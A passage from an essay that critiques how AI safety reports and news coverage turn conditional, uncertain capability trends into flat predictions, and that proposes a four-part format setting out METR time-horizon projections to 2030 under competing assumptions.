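The key messages of the *International AI Safety Report* also present a past trend as a projection. In the main text, Bengio and colleagues write that algorithmic efficiency has improved by 2x to 6x a year and that experts disagree about whether this can last. In the key messages, they write that training methods "are also projected" to become two to six times more efficient each year. The range comes from Ho and colleagues, whose data end in 2023, and it expresses their uncertainty about the past average. Anyone who reads it as a forecast will conclude that gains below 2x a year are unlikely, which nobody has shown.

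The UK AI Security Institute measured the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, using experts' estimates of how long each task takes a person. Its chapter on agents gives a doubling time of roughly eight months "as an estimated upper bound", so progress may have been faster. The executive summary gives eight months without saying it is an upper bound, and a reader would reasonably take that as the central estimate. The institute has since shortened its estimate of the doubling time.

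Reporters can drop a condition that the experts stated. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can do has doubled every four to seven months, then writes that AI agents will soon do work that takes programmers days or weeks "if this rate of improvement continues". dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* omits the condition and states that the agents "will soon complete" such tasks. The panel's wording was already loose, because "soon" covers dates that are months apart. Starting from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, AI would reach two weeks of work (80 hours) in January 2027 if the length doubles every four months and in September 2027 if it doubles every seven.

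The table sets the longer wordings beside the shorter ones.

| Who | Longer wording | Shorter wording |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Efficiency has improved 2x to 6x a year, and experts disagree about whether this will last | Efficiency is "projected" to improve 2x to 6x a year |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber task length doubles in eight months at most | Cyber task length doubles in about eight months |
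| Government Office for Science | Even if progress slows a lot, companies could still gain from better products | "AI capabilities will continue to increase" |
| UN panel, then dpa-AFX | AI will soon do tasks of days or weeks if the rate continues | AI will soon do tasks of days or weeks |

### Whether progress can stop

The Government Office for Science's first key finding is a forecast that capabilities "will continue to increase", although the office puts estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its work. In the foreword, the government's chief scientific adviser writes that the scenarios are not predictions, but also forecasts that AI will clearly have a profound impact by 2030.

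The finding also conflicts with the OECD's conclusion of four months earlier. One of the four scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues is a plateau at about the level of late 2025, and they found the evidence "insufficient to discount" any of them. They assign no probabilities either. Two of the five British scenarios include slower progress, but none includes a plateau. For the original set in 2023, the office's team combined extreme outcomes for five uncertainties into 32 possible futures, kept the 13 that were internally consistent, and asked experts to vote for the five most diverse and informative. The office used the same method for the new set. Because the experts were not judging likelihood, the lack of a plateau scenario is not evidence that AI will keep improving.

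Events support the finding better. METR's time horizon for the best models more than tripled between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If "plateau" means no improvement after October 2025, when the OECD's evidence ends, that scenario had already failed before the British one appeared. A plateau could still begin at a higher level, so an official who uses the OECD scenarios today should raise the starting point. This is easy to miss because the OECD paper's table of current abilities describes AI in late 2024.

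The finding is weaker than its wording suggests, because the Government Office for Science goes on to explain that even with a significant slowdown, gains could come from new ways to build AI into products. Those gains depend on what companies do with models, so someone who expects the models themselves to stop improving could accept the finding. A clearer finding would be that the models have improved since the OECD's evidence ended and will probably be better in 2030 than now, with a stated probability for the forecast.

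### One paragraph in four parts

Bengio and colleagues' paragraph on software tasks gives the 30-minute figure, the seven-month doubling, the condition, the resulting dates and two warnings in about 170 words. It is one of their best paragraphs, but a reader who doubts the seven-month pace can't tell from it what to expect instead. The version below keeps their starting figures from late 2025 and adds the main disputes, including some that arose later.

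1. Observed and agreed. METR has recorded which of 170 software tasks each AI model passes, and how long the tasks take skilled people who are new to them. From these records it estimates that the best models of late 2025 succeed 80% of the time on 30-minute tasks, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2019. Few researchers dispute this as a rough description of performance on METR's tasks.
2. Fitted trend. A line through the estimates for 2019 to 2025 gives a doubling every seven months. The models released since 2024 give about four months, but there are fewer of them.
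3. Assumptions and disputes. Which pace lasts matters most, and forecasters disagree about it. Whitfill and colleagues project slower growth in compute after 2028, which would slow the trend. Ge and colleagues think that progress may level off, but METR's results show little sign of this so far. METR and Naam doubt that the tests represent ordinary software work. For unsupervised work, many employers would need more than 80% success, which METR has not measured directly.
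4. Results. In January 2030, models would complete software tasks of the following lengths with 80% success:

| Assumption | Length of task |
|---|---|
| The seven-month pace lasts | 58 hours, or a week and a half of work |
| The four-month pace lasts | 2,048 hours, or about a year of work |
| The seven-month pace lasts, but compute grows half as fast from January 2028 | 18 hours, or about two days |
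| The seven-month pace lasts until the end of 2027, then progress stops | 5 hours |
| The seven-month pace lasts, but horizons on ordinary work are 3.3 to 33 times shorter | 2 to 18 hours of ordinary work |

The compute row uses the model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which the horizon's growth rate falls in proportion to compute's growth rate. The last row uses Naam's comparison of METR's horizons with OpenAI's internal data, before and after adjusting for METR's use of newcomers.

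Readers can also update the results themselves. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Starting from that estimate instead of 30 minutes roughly doubles every length in the table without changing the assumptions.

### What the longer version costs

The new version has about 280 words, including the table, so a document that treated every projection this way would be much longer. A summary would hardly need to grow, though. The key message about software tasks, which has 31 words, could read "By early 2030, AI models could usually do software tasks that take a person a week and a half if the trend since 2019 holds, or a year if the faster pace since 2024 does." That is four words longer, and it includes the dispute that affects the date most.

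Losing a single headline figure is a more serious drawback. A minister can do little with a range from five hours to a year, and journalists will probably report only one end of it. Authors who agree on a central case should name it and say why they prefer it.

A large panel may not agree on a single pace of progress. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quotes Maria Ressa, the UN panel's other co-chair, as saying that the panel required broad scientific consensus to include a finding. Members who disagree about the pace can still agree on what follows from each pace, because that is mostly arithmetic. The four-part form would have let the panel replace "soon" with two dates and explain why they differ.

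A list of assumptions can also make them all look equally doubtful. In the table, a plateau at the end of 2027 gets as much space as the seven-month pace, although the trend has lasted for years and the plateau is so far only a possibility. People who want to delay regulation could cite the whole table as proof that nobody knows where AI capabilities are heading.

Ordering the assumptions by their effect on the result, as in the third part, helps only a little, since an assumption can have a large effect and still be very likely to hold. The evidence for each one has to appear beside it, even if that takes another sentence. For the plateau, the relevant evidence is that METR's results show little sign of levelling off so far. Omitting this would give a false impression of how open the question is.
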